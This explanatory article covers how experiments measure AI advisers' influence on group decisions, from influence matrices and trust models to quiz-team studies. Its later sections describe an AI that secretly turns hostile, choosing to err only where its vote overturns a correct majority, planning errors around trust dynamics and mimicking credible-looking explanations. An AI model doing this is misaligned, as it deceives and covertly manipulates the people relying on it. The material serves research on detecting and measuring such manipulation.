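# Manipulation of group decisions by AI advisers: how experiments measure it

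## How influence inside a group is measured

Manipulation of group decisions by AI advisers occurs when an AI system that several people consult for answers or arguments covertly steers a choice they make together. Researchers study it mainly in controlled experiments in which three or four people work through a series of questions, an AI offers its own answers, and the people decide how much to believe the AI and one another. An AI teammate answers or speaks as a member of the group, while an AI adviser only makes recommendations. Most research on AI advice pairs one person with one AI, and several of the group experiments come from overlapping teams at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

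Researchers need to measure how much an AI influenced a team before they can say it pushed the team in a bad direction. *Predictive models for human–AI nexus in group decision making* (Askarisichani, Bullo and colleagues, 2022) defines social influence, following social psychology, as a change in a person's belief, attitude or behaviour that results from what somebody else does. This definition is causal, so applying it requires some idea of what the person would have believed otherwise, which the common measures capture only indirectly.

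### The influence matrix and DeGroot's model

The most direct way to measure influence is to ask group members how much each person influenced them. In the experiments that Askarisichani and colleagues describe, groups of four answered quiz questions, and after every few questions each member divided 100 imaginary chips among everyone in the group, including themselves. The chips represented how much each person had influenced that member's final answers, and the chips members kept represented the part of their answers that the discussion had not changed. Dividing a member's chips by 100 gives a row of shares that adds up to one, and stacking all the members' rows gives the influence matrix.

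Those groups rated their AI helpers separately. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) instead includes the AI in the matrix. A team of three people and one AI has three rows and four columns, because the AI receives weight but doesn't give any. The matrix for an invented team might look like this.

| Who gives weight | to Ana | to Ben | to Chloe | to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
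| Ana | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Chloe | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Each entry is an influence weight. To get from weights to opinions takes a rule, and the standard one is the averaging model of the statistician Morris DeGroot: each person's new opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, with that person's row as the weights. Suppose the team must judge whether a statement is true, and its members start with these probabilities that it is: Ana 0.30, Ben 0.50, Chloe 0.40, the AI 0.90. Ana's new opinion is

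0.40 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.52.

She has moved from "probably false" to "probably true". Without the AI, and with her other three weights scaled up to add to one, she would have ended at 0.36. The AI's 30% weight was enough to change her answer, but only narrowly. If the AI had started at 0.80, she would have ended at 0.49, still "probably false".

If the team keeps averaging, the model has an odd consequence. The AI listens to nobody, so its 0.90 stays put while the others mix it in again and again, and in the end all three people arrive at 0.90. This happens for any positive weight on the AI, however small. People are more stubborn than that. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, an extension of DeGroot's, ties each person to their starting point:

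new opinion = (1 − own weight) × (weighted average of current opinions) + own weight × first opinion.

Ana's own weight is 0.40, so her opinion after the first step is now 0.60 × 0.52 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.43, still on the "false" side. If the exchange continues, Ana, Ben and Chloe settle at about 0.52, 0.57 and 0.65. The AI has still moved the team to "true", but nobody has simply adopted its opinion. Askarisichani and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, this is the only model whose predictions of opinion change have been confirmed by a sustained line of experiments with people. Noah Friedkin is one of them, and the experiments they list are largely their own, so independent testing would be welcome.

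The same column of AI weights can therefore mean that the AI sways the group slightly or largely determines its decision, depending on how long the group talks and how firmly people hold to their first view. The AI can also influence Ana indirectly, through Chloe. In *Modeling Human-AI Team Decision Making*, Ye, Bullo and colleagues (2022) summarise the matrix of weights among the human members with eigenvector centrality, a score that counts weight from an influential member more than weight from a marginal one.

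### Transactive memory and why quizzes suit its study

The usual explanation for the weights is transactive memory, a concept from the psychologist Daniel Wegner's work in the 1980s. It is a group's shared knowledge of who is good at what. In an office, for example, one colleague knows the tax rules, another remembers the clients, and everyone knows whom to ask. Each member keeps updating their estimates of how good the others are at the task, called appraisals, and gives more influence to those they rate higher.

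Researchers mostly study this with intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer. Trivia questions are the standard example. In everyday groups, people gain influence through rank, rewards, threats or likeability as well as knowledge, but on a question about capital cities there is little reason to follow anyone except the person most likely to know. The experimenter can also reveal the answer after each round, which shows members who was right and gives the researcher an objective record of accuracy to compare with the weights. These tasks are less realistic, however, because real decisions seldom have a known correct answer.

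Even with feedback, the weights members give each other only partly follow accuracy. Askarisichani and colleagues found that members with more expertise received more influence, but so did confident members. Members who did badly were worse at spotting the experts and tended to rate everyone about the same. The effect of confidence seems the most worrying for AI, because a language model can state a wrong answer as fluently and firmly as a right one.

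Learning from a track record assumes that ability stays roughly constant. This is reasonable for people taking a quiz, whose knowledge changes little between rounds. But whoever controls an AI can change its behaviour from one question to the next, and then even a well-functioning transactive memory will hold an outdated estimate of the AI's ability.

### Points, shifted estimates and switched answers

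Researchers use three main measures of influence. The first, described above, is the points or chips that members allocate across the group, which has the advantage of covering everyone at once. In one version, members hand out chips afterwards to report who influenced them, but people may not know what swayed them. In the other, Musaffar and colleagues' trivia game, points count towards the score only when they are placed on members who answered correctly, so a player's allocation is partly an opinion of the others and partly a bet. Both versions share a weakness, which is that each member has a fixed total to allocate. The AI's share can therefore rise because Ben had a bad round, even if nobody thinks any better of the AI. And when Ben and the AI give the same answer, researchers can learn very little from how the points are split between them.

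Weight of advice, the second measure, avoids self-report altogether. It comes from the judge-advisor system, an experimental set-up in which a person (the judge) makes a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, is advised that the distance is 600 km and settles on 480 km has moved 80 of the 200 km toward the advice, a weight of 0.40. The weight is 0 if the person keeps their first guess and 1 if they adopt the advice outright. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that, if the person really is averaging the two, a weight w corresponds to treating the advice as w/(1 − w) times as precise as their own prior view. At 0.40 they treat the advice as two thirds as precise, and at 0.50 as equally precise.

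The ratio does not always fall between zero and one. People sometimes move away from the advice, which makes the ratio negative, or overshoot it, which makes the ratio greater than one. When the advice is close to the first estimate, the denominator is close to zero, so a small change in the answer can produce a large weight. For example, a first estimate of 400, advice of 404 and a final answer of 410 give a weight of 2.5, which has little meaning.

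Average weights can also mislead. A mean weight of 0.40 might describe a hundred people who each moved 40% of the way to the advice, or forty who copied the adviser and sixty who ignored it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues used more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and modelled people as first choosing whether to decline, adopt or compromise, before any averaging. Compromise was the most common choice overall and outright adoption was fairly rare, but results varied widely between studies, and in some, people declined more often than they compromised. A hostile adviser that a few people copy completely poses a different manipulation problem from one that shifts everyone slightly.

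Weight of advice also reflects only people's best guesses, not how sure they are of them. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports that advice can have an effect even when its weight is zero. The closer the advice was to people's initial estimates, the more confident they became in their final answers. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* makes a related case for measuring changes in the whole spread of probabilities. Ignoring confidence could be a problem in a group, because confident members attract influence. For example, an AI that agrees with Ben doesn't change his estimate but may make him harder to persuade.

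Researchers can't measure how far an answer moves on a multiple-choice question, so they use the third measure, the switch rate. They record a person's first answer, show the AI's answer, and count how often people change to it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) computes the rate only over cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. This is sensible because people who already agree have nothing to switch. A cruder measure, agreement, counts every match between the final answer and the AI's. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that agreement doesn't distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already had the same answer.

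A switch rate doesn't show whether switching was wise. Suppose someone disagrees with the AI 20 times, and the AI is right in 12 of those cases and wrong in 8. If the person switches to the AI's answer 10 times, the switch rate is 50% whether all ten of those answers are correct or only two are. Researchers therefore distinguish over-reliance, following the AI when it is wrong, from under-reliance, rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that try to make this distinction and found that they count the two differently.

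| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Older count | Count based on disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | left out |

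The top row matters most for manipulation because the person had the right answer and lost it. In the bottom row, the person had already made the error before the AI gave its advice. The older scheme still counts that error as AI influence, while the newer one excludes the case. Neither approach is quite right for a group, because an AI that backs Ben's mistake doesn't change his answer but may stop Ana and Chloe from talking him out of it, or persuade them to adopt it.

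Over-reliance is a behaviour, and one possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems and ignore contradictory information from other sources, even when that information is correct. A high switch rate alone does not demonstrate automation bias, since people may have good reason to follow an AI that is usually right. A cleaner test would show people the same answers from a source with the same track record and change only whether it is labelled "AI" or "person".

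Weight of advice and the switch rate both require people to commit to an answer before the AI advises them, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collected this initial answer. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this method fails with chatbots, because a long exchange has no single moment of advice and the AI may shape how people frame a question before they have an answer to record. The objection also applies to group chat, where a member's view after ten minutes partly reflects what everyone has said.

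### How much weight the AI deserves

A large weight on the AI is no sign of trouble in itself. If the AI is the best player on the team, the others ought to listen to it, and for questions with two options there is an exact account of how much. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that if voters make their errors independently, the group is most likely to be right when it adds up weighted votes, with each voter's weight equal to

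w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the voter's accuracy and ln the natural logarithm. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) notes that this is the rule statisticians know as naive Bayes, and the reasoning is short. If both options start out equally likely, a vote from someone who is right 75% of the time makes the chosen option 0.75/0.25 = 3 times as likely as the other. A vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 1.5. Independent pieces of evidence multiply, and logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum.

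If Ana, Ben and Chloe are each right 60% of the time and the AI is right 75% of the time, each person's vote should have a weight of ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 and the AI's a weight of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. The AI should therefore outvote any two people, whose combined weight is 0.81, but not all three, whose combined weight is 1.22. The AI should have about 47% of the total weight and each person about 17.5%.

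| How the team decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Majority of the three people, no AI | 64.8% |
| Four equal votes, a coin toss for ties | 70.2% |
| Copy the AI | 75.0% |
| Log-odds weights | 75.6% |

The ideal rule beats simply copying the AI by less than one percentage point. A team that defers to this AI almost completely is making nearly the best use of it, so an observer could not call the team gullible from its weights alone. But if the AI began to answer every question wrongly and the team kept its log-odds weights, the team would be right only when all three people were, which is 21.6% of the time.

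*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) describes how the weight the rule gives an adviser falls to zero at 50% accuracy and turns negative below it. On a two-option question, a reliably wrong adviser is as useful as a reliably right one if the team knows to choose the opposite of what the adviser recommends. The damage a hostile AI does therefore comes from the difference between its real accuracy and the accuracy the team believes it has.

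Estimating accuracy is harder than the formula suggests. An AI with a true accuracy of 75% will get between six and nine of its first ten answers right in about 87% of cases, and a team that treated those scores as its true accuracy would give it a weight anywhere from 0.41 to 2.20. Estimation is even harder without an answer key. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a judge who can check others' answers only against their own, which may be wrong. To a judge who is right 60% of the time, the 75% AI appears to be right 55% of the time and a 60% colleague 52%, so the gap between them shrinks from fifteen points to three.

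The weights also depend on the number of options. Ye and colleagues used questions with four options, and in one of their models they assume that a mistaken voter is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong answers. Under that assumption, two people are unlikely to choose the same wrong answer by chance, and the weight becomes ln(3p/(1 − p)), which is 1.50 for each person and 2.20 for the AI. Two people who agree should now overrule the AI. All these figures assume that members' errors are independent, which isn't true when several members have drawn on the same source and make correlated errors.

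### Telling error from deception

People cannot tell from a wrong answer alone why an AI gave it. An AI that names the wrong capital may simply have made an error. An AI influences people honestly if it gives the answer its evidence supports and they change their minds, even if the answer turns out to be false. Deception means choosing an answer or argument in order to produce a false belief. Manipulation means steering a decision by means hidden from those who make it, in the experiments usually towards an outcome that is bad for them. Deception and manipulation often occur together, but either can occur alone. If players know that the AI is allowed to bluff, they may be deceived, but not by hidden means. An AI could also manipulate players using only true statements, by selecting which ones to mention.

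A single question can't distinguish an AI that errs at random from one that chooses when to err, so the evidence has to come from the pattern of wrong answers across many questions. Suppose the team keeps the weights it learned while the AI was right 75% of the time, and is then paired with one of two AIs that are each right on 56.8% of questions. The first errs at random. The second sees the people's answers first and answers wrongly only when exactly two of the three people are right, because its vote then overturns a correct majority. The team gets 62.5% of questions right with the first AI and 50.4% with the second. Since both AIs are right equally often, the twelve-point difference comes entirely from which questions they get wrong.

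An experiment on deception therefore needs a condition in which the AI errs as often as the deceptive one, but at random. The size of the reported harm depends heavily on the comparator, the condition against which the harm is measured. The invented team scores 12 points lower with the selective AI than with one that errs at random, 14 points lower than with no AI, and 25 points lower than with the helpful AI it replaced. A study that compares the selective AI only with the helpful one will report the largest drop, most of which could occur simply because the AI became worse at trivia.

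Experiments on manipulation also need to vary what people know about the AI. If some teams are told beforehand that it may be working against them and others are not, the difference in their losses measures how much the concealment contributed. There is some precedent in research on human advisers. Bonaccio, in *Determining the relative importance of antecedents to advice utilization during decision-making*, varied the adviser's expertise, confidence and intentions, along with the presence of other advisers, in a single study, whereas earlier studies had examined these factors one at a time. Varying them together matters because people who see a run of bad advice have to guess whether the adviser is incompetent or hostile. An incompetent adviser deserves less weight on every question, while a hostile one deserves the least weight on questions where its vote would decide the outcome.

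## Quiz teams with honest but fallible AI teammates

An honest AI teammate still gets some questions wrong, so its team has to judge from its record how much to rely on it. Experiments with honest AIs show how much influence weights change in response to reliability alone, which gives a baseline for judging a deceptive AI.

### Choosing among four imperfect AIs

In the 2022 experiment by Ye and colleagues, thirty teams of four people each answered 45 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history and science, with four AIs available to help. Each AI gave the correct answer with a fixed probability between 60% and 90%. The teams knew only that every AI was right at least half the time.

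Members first answered alone, then saw one another's answers and discussed them in a text chat. They had 15 seconds to decide whether to consult an AI, and which one, before settling on a final answer. A team could consult only one AI per question, and if its members did not agree on a final answer, it counted as wrong. Members then saw the correct answer. After every five questions, they reported how much each teammate had influenced them and rated the accuracy of all four AIs.

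A correct answer earned four points, a wrong answer lost one, and consulting an AI deducted one point either way. A team with probability p of being right could expect 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 points without an AI and 5p − 2 points with one. Consulting increased the expected score only if it raised the team's chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. A team that was 60% sure of its answer would expect 2.00 points by answering alone and 1.75 by copying an AI that was right 75% of the time. A team guessing among the four options would expect 0.25 points alone and 1.75 by copying the AI. Teams consulted an AI on about 26% of questions.

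Ye and colleagues tried to predict whether a team would answer or consult an AI, and which answer or AI it would choose. Their Bayesian model estimates everyone's accuracy from past answers. Their influence model relies on what members reported. It adds up the eigenvector centrality of the members who supported each answer, and it uses the members' ratings of the AIs. Two further models add prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain and misjudge very small and very large probabilities. The researchers estimated each team's attitudes to risk from 30 of its questions and tested all the models on the other 15.

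| Model | Main error score (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the team's actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among eight actions | 2.08 | 12.5% |
| Bayesian | 1.08 | 28% |
| Influence | 1.14 | 31% |
| Bayesian with prospect theory | 0.55 | 31% |
| Influence with prospect theory | 0.57 | 33% |

Prospect theory cut the error roughly in half on the main score, but that score is lenient. It compares a model's forecast with the most similar forecast that would have ranked the team's actual choice first or tied for first. If a model gives 90% to one action and 10% to another, and the team takes the second, the error is only 0.69, which is lower than the Bayesian model's average error. The percentages in the last column are converted from a stricter score in the paper. On that score, attitudes to risk improve the predictions by only a few points, because past accuracy and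 reported influence already account for most of what the models could predict.

Teams that paid for an AI's answer mostly followed it. Models that used only the people's answers predicted the team's final choice about as well as random guessing. Adding the AI's answer raised the typical probability they gave to the team's actual choice from 24–29% to 55–61%. In the influence model, the best-fitting weight on the AI was 0.9, leaving 0.1 for the four people combined.

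Askarisichani and colleagues, who review the same experiments, call this over-reliance and write that teams found it hard to reconcile a wrong answer from the AI with potentially correct answers from members. The weight of 0.9 doesn't show over-reliance by itself, because teams probably consulted an AI mainly when they were unsure. Under the log-odds rule for four options, an AI that is right 75% of the time should get a weight of 2.20. Four people who each have a 35% chance of being right should get a combined weight of 1.92, so the team should choose the AI's answer even if all four agree on another. If each has a 40% chance, their combined weight rises to 2.77, and the team should choose their answer instead. Whether the teams relied on the AI too much could therefore depend on small differences in how hard the questions were.

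The review also reports that people judged one another's ability accurately but struggled to judge the AIs', and that they were too cautious to explore what the AIs could do. They may have struggled partly because they saw so few of the AIs' answers. Team members watched each other answer all 45 questions, but each AI consultation lost the team a point, and a typical team made only about 12, or three per AI if spread evenly. An AI that is right 60% of the time will get three out of three about one time in five, and an AI that is right 90% of the time will miss at least one of three about one time in four.

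### How trust follows a track record

The Bayesian model above gives successes and failures equal weight when it updates its estimate of accuracy. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, let people react to them differently. In their model, a person's trust in a machine follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. Musaffar and colleagues use a version that starts everyone at a trust of 0.50:

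trust ~ Beta(1 + ws·ns, 1 + wf·nf).

Here ns and nf are the numbers of successes and failures so far, and ws and wf are the person's sensitivity to each. The mean of the distribution is the first term divided by the sum of the two:

mean trust = (1 + ws·ns) / (2 + ws·ns + wf·nf).

After 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones, mean trust is 8/12 = 0.67 if both sensitivities are 1. If wrong answers count three times as much as right ones, mean trust is 8/18 = 0.44.

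More experience doesn't close this gap. For a machine with reliability r, trust eventually settles at

r·ws / (r·ws + (1 − r)·wf).

Someone who weighs an AI's failures three times as heavily as its successes ends up with a trust of 0.50 in an AI that is right 75% of the time, and 0.75 in one that is right 90% of the time. Trust can therefore be stable and based on plenty of evidence but still not match the AI's accuracy.

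Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each steered four simulated drones while watching for threats. The drones' threat detectors were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. With settings fitted to each person, the model predicted trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most participants gave failures more weight than successes, but the researchers identified three distinct types, which they named Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. An average sensitivity could therefore describe any particular team member poorly.

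An experimenter who sees trust fall faster than it rose can't conclude from this alone that people are more sensitive to failure than to success. For the person with equal sensitivities whose trust is 0.67, another success raises it to 0.69, while another failure lowers it to 0.62, a change twice as large. Failure changes trust more in this case because the person expects success.

The model does not account for the order of events. Seven right answers followed by three wrong ones produce the same trust as the reverse order, although people may well care more about recent performance. In the model, each new answer also changes trust less as the record grows. With equal sensitivities, after 70 successes and 30 failures, one more failure lowers trust by less than one percentage point. Trust in an AI with a long good record would therefore fall slowly once the AI began to fail. A hostile AI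 can use the same equations to plan its errors.

Musaffar and colleagues convert trust into influence weights by applying the model to every member of the team, including the person giving the weights, and dividing each trust value by the total. They allow different sensitivities for people and for the AI. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have each answered 6 of 10 questions correctly and the AI has answered 7 correctly. The weights Ana gives then depend on how she treats the AI's three failures.

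| Member | Trust, all failures count once | Weight | Trust, AI's failures count three times | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.58 | 24.1% | 0.58 | 26.6% |
| Ben | 0.58 | 24.1% | 0.58 | 26.6% |
| Chloe | 0.58 | 24.1% | 0.58 | 26.6% |
| AI | 0.67 | 27.6% | 0.44 | 20.3% |

Ana trusts Ben exactly as much in both cases, but his weight rises because her trust in the AI is lower.

Weighting teammates in proportion to trust also gives a good AI less influence than its accuracy warrants. If trust exactly matched accuracy, with each person at 60% and the AI at 75%, the AI would receive 29% of the weight. The log-odds rule for two-option questions gave it 47%. Ana could therefore underweight the AI without being biased against it.

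The model is easy to interpret but has predicted weights poorly. Musaffar and colleagues found that, in their trivia game, it predicted the actual weights less accurately than a model that gave everyone an equal share. They suggest that people have biases that a count of right and wrong answers can't capture. The model also leaves out what members learn about an AI from each other. *TIP* (2023), which models trust in teams of several people and several robots, notes that very little research exists on such teams. It draws on online reputation systems, which let a buyer judge a seller they have never dealt with. Similarly, Chloe could lose trust in an AI because of what Ben tells her about it.

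### Muting an AI or adopting its answer

A more recent experiment let teams act directly on their distrust. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams of up to three, worked with 16 AIs. Entrants in an open competition had built the AIs on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well over a year old. The AIs' accuracy on the tournament questions ranged from 30% to 80%. Before each round or game, each team picked two AIs, which it knew only by their nicknames and from watching them play.

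The game separated two decisions. In the first phase, a moderator read out a question whose clues became gradually easier, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned 10 points. A wrong interruption lost the team 5 points and shut all its players out of the question. Teams could mute an AI only before the game or between questions, so they had to decide whether to let it interrupt before they knew what it would say. A muted AI could not interrupt for the rest of the game.

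The team that answered correctly went on to a three-part bonus question. The team's human members agreed on a first answer, then saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Muted AIs still took part in this phase, so a team could silence an AI that interrupted rashly and still use its answers here.

Muting rates ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the theme of the round, and an AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. A single bad mistake could prompt a team to mute an AI. When one question began by describing a large-headed man with a multi-coloured top hat, an AI interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

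Gor and colleagues estimate that muting earned eight of the nine teams more points than leaving their AIs on would have. The teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance what every AI would answer. However, they muted at the best moment only 9% of the time, too late 73% of the time and too early 18% of the time. When they muted too early, they did so by an average of 9.8 questions, about half a round. The researchers also report that muting came 3.4 questions too early on average across all decisions, but this is inconsistent with their other figures. Even if every late decision had been only slightly late, the average would be at most about 1.8 questions early.

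In the bonus phase, adoption of the AIs' answers ranged from 28% to 86%. The teams' final answers were correct 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the people's first answers and 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI's. Picking the better of the two AIs with hindsight would have reached only 77.6%.

The overall error rates are low. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help by keeping a wrong answer when an AI had a correct one, and they gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time. Gor and colleagues conclude that under-reliance was the bigger problem. Their breakdown by whether either AI supported the team's first answer is more informative than these overall rates.

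| Team's first answer | Either AI agreed with it? | Cases | Reliance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | yes | 31 | 64.5% |
| wrong | no | 967 | 2.0% |
| right | yes | 604 | 0.5% |
| right | no | 62 | 12.9% |

The 1.7% figure is low mainly because at least one AI supported the team in most cases where the team started out right. When neither did, the team abandoned its correct answer about one time in eight. This rate is more relevant to manipulation, although it is based on only eight errors. The paper's text links such errors to AIs that agreed on a wrong answer, but its table shows the two AIs disagreeing with each other in every case of over-reliance. The denominators also add up to 1,664, while the paper counts 1,440 bonus decisions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

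About half of the missed help came from 31 cases in which one AI supported the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The teams may also have been following a reasonable policy that sometimes failed, which was to keep their answer if one AI agreed with it. The same table implies at least 183 cases in which the team was right, one AI agreed and the other did not, so a team that always followed this policy would have been right far more often than wrong.

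Teams that were confident in a wrong first answer missed available help 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for teams that were unsure. The AIs' confidence scores were little use for resolving disagreements, because a score of 90% from one AI didn't mean the same as 90% from another. Teams that chose an answer by comparing the scores were right only slightly more than half the time.

The AIs' explanations influenced people partly for the wrong reasons. Quotation marks and wording similar to the question's were good predictors of which explanation people chose, but weak predictors of whether the answer was correct. Signs that the AI had understood the question predicted correctness much better. Citing specific clues was the only feature that ranked highly as a predictor of both choice and correctness. These are correlations, since the researchers did not vary the explanations experimentally,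 but a dishonest AI could easily add quotations and echo a question's wording.

Teams got better at judging their AIs. When the two AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the correct one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. Teams also tended to draft the better AIs first. The rank correlation between draft order and points earned was 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 online, though the online figure was not statistically significant. Askarisichani and colleagues, by contrast, describe difficulty in judging AIs. The quiz players may have done better because they saw their AIs perform repeatedly without giving anything up for each look, but they were also experts playing a familiar game.

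### Whether people punish an AI's errors more than a person's

Psychologists have reported both that people judge algorithms too harshly and that they trust them too readily. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites studies of algorithm aversion, in which people often expect near-perfect performance from algorithms, lose trust in them quickly after an error, and excuse the same mistake more readily in a person. It also cites evidence of algorithm appreciation, in which people follow identical advice more often when they believe it comes from an algorithm. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also describes the evidence as mixed, and adds that nobody yet knows how people adjust their trust over repeated, natural conversations with an AI.

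The two findings are compatible if people start with higher expectations of machines. Suppose Ana begins with a trust of 0.90 in the AI and 0.50 in Ben, holds both views equally firmly, and is equally sensitive to failures by either. In Guo and Yang's general model, which allows different starting points, her initial trust could be Beta(9, 1) for the AI and Beta(5, 5) for Ben. After one failure each, her trust falls from 0.90 to 0.82 in the AI and from 0.50 to 0.45 in Ben. The drop is nearly twice as large for the AI, but she still trusts it far more than she trusts Ben. Researchers would therefore find aversion if they measured the drop in trust, but appreciation if they measured whose advice she followed.

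None of the quiz experiments separates harsher punishment of AI errors from higher expectations of AI. Ye and colleagues' teams had to pay to see an AI's answers but saw their teammates' for free. In the tournaments, players could mute an AI but not a person, and some of the distrust was warranted, since 29.4% of the AIs' interruptions were wrong, compared with 20.0% of the humans'. Guo and Yang's participants rated only drones, so their stronger reaction to failures might apply to human partners as well. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reports a penalty for errors by other advisers too. Participants trusted them less after errors and were less willing to use them again, and the size of this penalty did not differ significantly according to whether or how an AI assistant intervened.

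There is fairly good evidence that failures tend to change trust more than successes do, but much weaker evidence that people in groups penalise an AI more than a person with the same record. Testing the second claim would require a human and an AI teammate who start with equal trust, make the same errors on the same questions, and are equally visible to the team. Researchers could then use both trust ratings and influence weights to compare how strongly the team reacts to each teammate's failures.

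## The trivia game with a secretly hostile AI: design and scoring

The AIs' mistakes in these quiz experiments were not deliberate. Musaffar and colleagues kept the quiz format but had the AI start working against its team partway through, without telling the players. Twenty-five teams, each with three university students and one AI, played 25 rounds in person. A preprint of the study appeared in 2025. The version published in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, keeps the same game but seems to change one of the two models that the AI used to predict how players would react to its errors.

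### How a round worked

At the start of each round, the team chose an easy, medium or hard question. Each player answered it alone and rated their confidence. The software then revealed the AI's answer, and the players discussed the question in a text chat. Each player then divided 100 influence points among the AI and the three players, including themselves. Finally, they learned the correct answer and their score. The researchers told the players to form their own opinion of the AI but didn't tell them that it would start working against them.

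The AI gave only its choice of answer, without reasons, so the experiment tests how far wrong answers can mislead a team, not how persuasively an AI can argue. Unlike the teams in Ye and colleagues' experiment, the players never had to agree on a joint answer. The "group decision" is the sum of three separate allocations of points.

A sample round printed by Musaffar and colleagues shows how an AI's answer can sway players even without an explanation. It was the fourth round, and the AI had been right in the first three. Two players had answered Berkshire, while the third player and the AI had answered Hertfordshire. In the chat, both Berkshire players moved towards Hertfordshire, one of them "only because AI" had picked it. The player who had chosen Hertfordshire from the start became more confident, going from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale.

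The teams' choice of difficulty is slightly puzzling. In the researchers' breakdown of 375 rounds (15 teams' worth), teams chose hard questions 49% of the time, although average accuracy was only 35% on hard questions, compared with 42% on medium and 63% on easy ones. The preprint's scoring formula has no bonus for difficulty, so a team relying on its own knowledge should always have chosen easy questions. According to an unofficial online summary of the conference paper by Musaffar and colleagues, harder questions were worth more. If that is correct, a hard question would need to be worth about 1.8 times as much as an easy one to be a sensible choice. The mix of difficulties barely changed once the AI turned hostile, so a bonus would probably not distort a comparison of the two phases much.

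### What the scoring rule rewards

The score for a round is the number of points that the players placed on members who had the correct answer. Musaffar and colleagues write it as

Score = 1ᵀAp.

A is the team's influence matrix. The vector p has one entry per member, 1 if that member was right and 0 if not. Multiplying A by p gives each player's score, and 1ᵀ, a row of three ones, adds the three scores.

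Call the players in the sample round Ana, Ben and Chloe, and suppose they allocated their points like this.

| Who gives points | to Ana (Berkshire) | to Ben (Hertfordshire) | to Chloe (Berkshire) | to the AI (Hertfordshire) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Ben | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Chloe | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

If the correct answer is Hertfordshire, p = (0, 1, 0, 1). Ana scores 20 + 40 = 60, Ben scores 80 and Chloe scores 70, so the team earns 210 points out of 300. The formula uses shares instead of points, which gives a score of 2.10 out of 3. If the correct answer is Berkshire, the same allocation earns 90 points.

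The researchers later had language models replay the game, using instructions with an example that calculates this sum incorrectly. The example awards 55 points for an allocation that should earn 45, because it counts points placed on a player who gave a different answer. The preprint doesn't indicate whether the students saw the same example.

Musaffar and colleagues argue that the rule encourages players to appraise their teammates accurately. This is only partly true. Players do need to know who is reliable in order to work out which answer is most likely to be right, but they gain nothing by matching the size of their bets to their beliefs. Suppose Ana thinks Hertfordshire is 60% likely to be correct and Berkshire 40%. If she puts x points on members who answered Hertfordshire and the rest on members who answered Berkshire, her expected score is

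0.60x + 0.40(100 − x) = 40 + 0.20x.

Every point she moves to Hertfordshire adds 0.20 to her expected score, so she should bet all 100 on it. She should also bet all 100 if she thinks Hertfordshire is 51% likely, or 99%.

| Points on Hertfordshire / Berkshire | Expected score | Score if Berkshire is right | Expected score under a quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| 80 / 20 | 56 | 20 | 44 |
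| 60 / 40 | 52 | 40 | 52 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last column uses a quadratic scoring rule instead, a standard way to reward honest probabilities. It awards 100 × (2 × the share on the correct answer − the sum of the squared shares). Under this rule, Ana does best by splitting her points 60/40, which matches her beliefs. The rule is harder to explain to players than the linear one, but the points would reflect what they think much more accurately.

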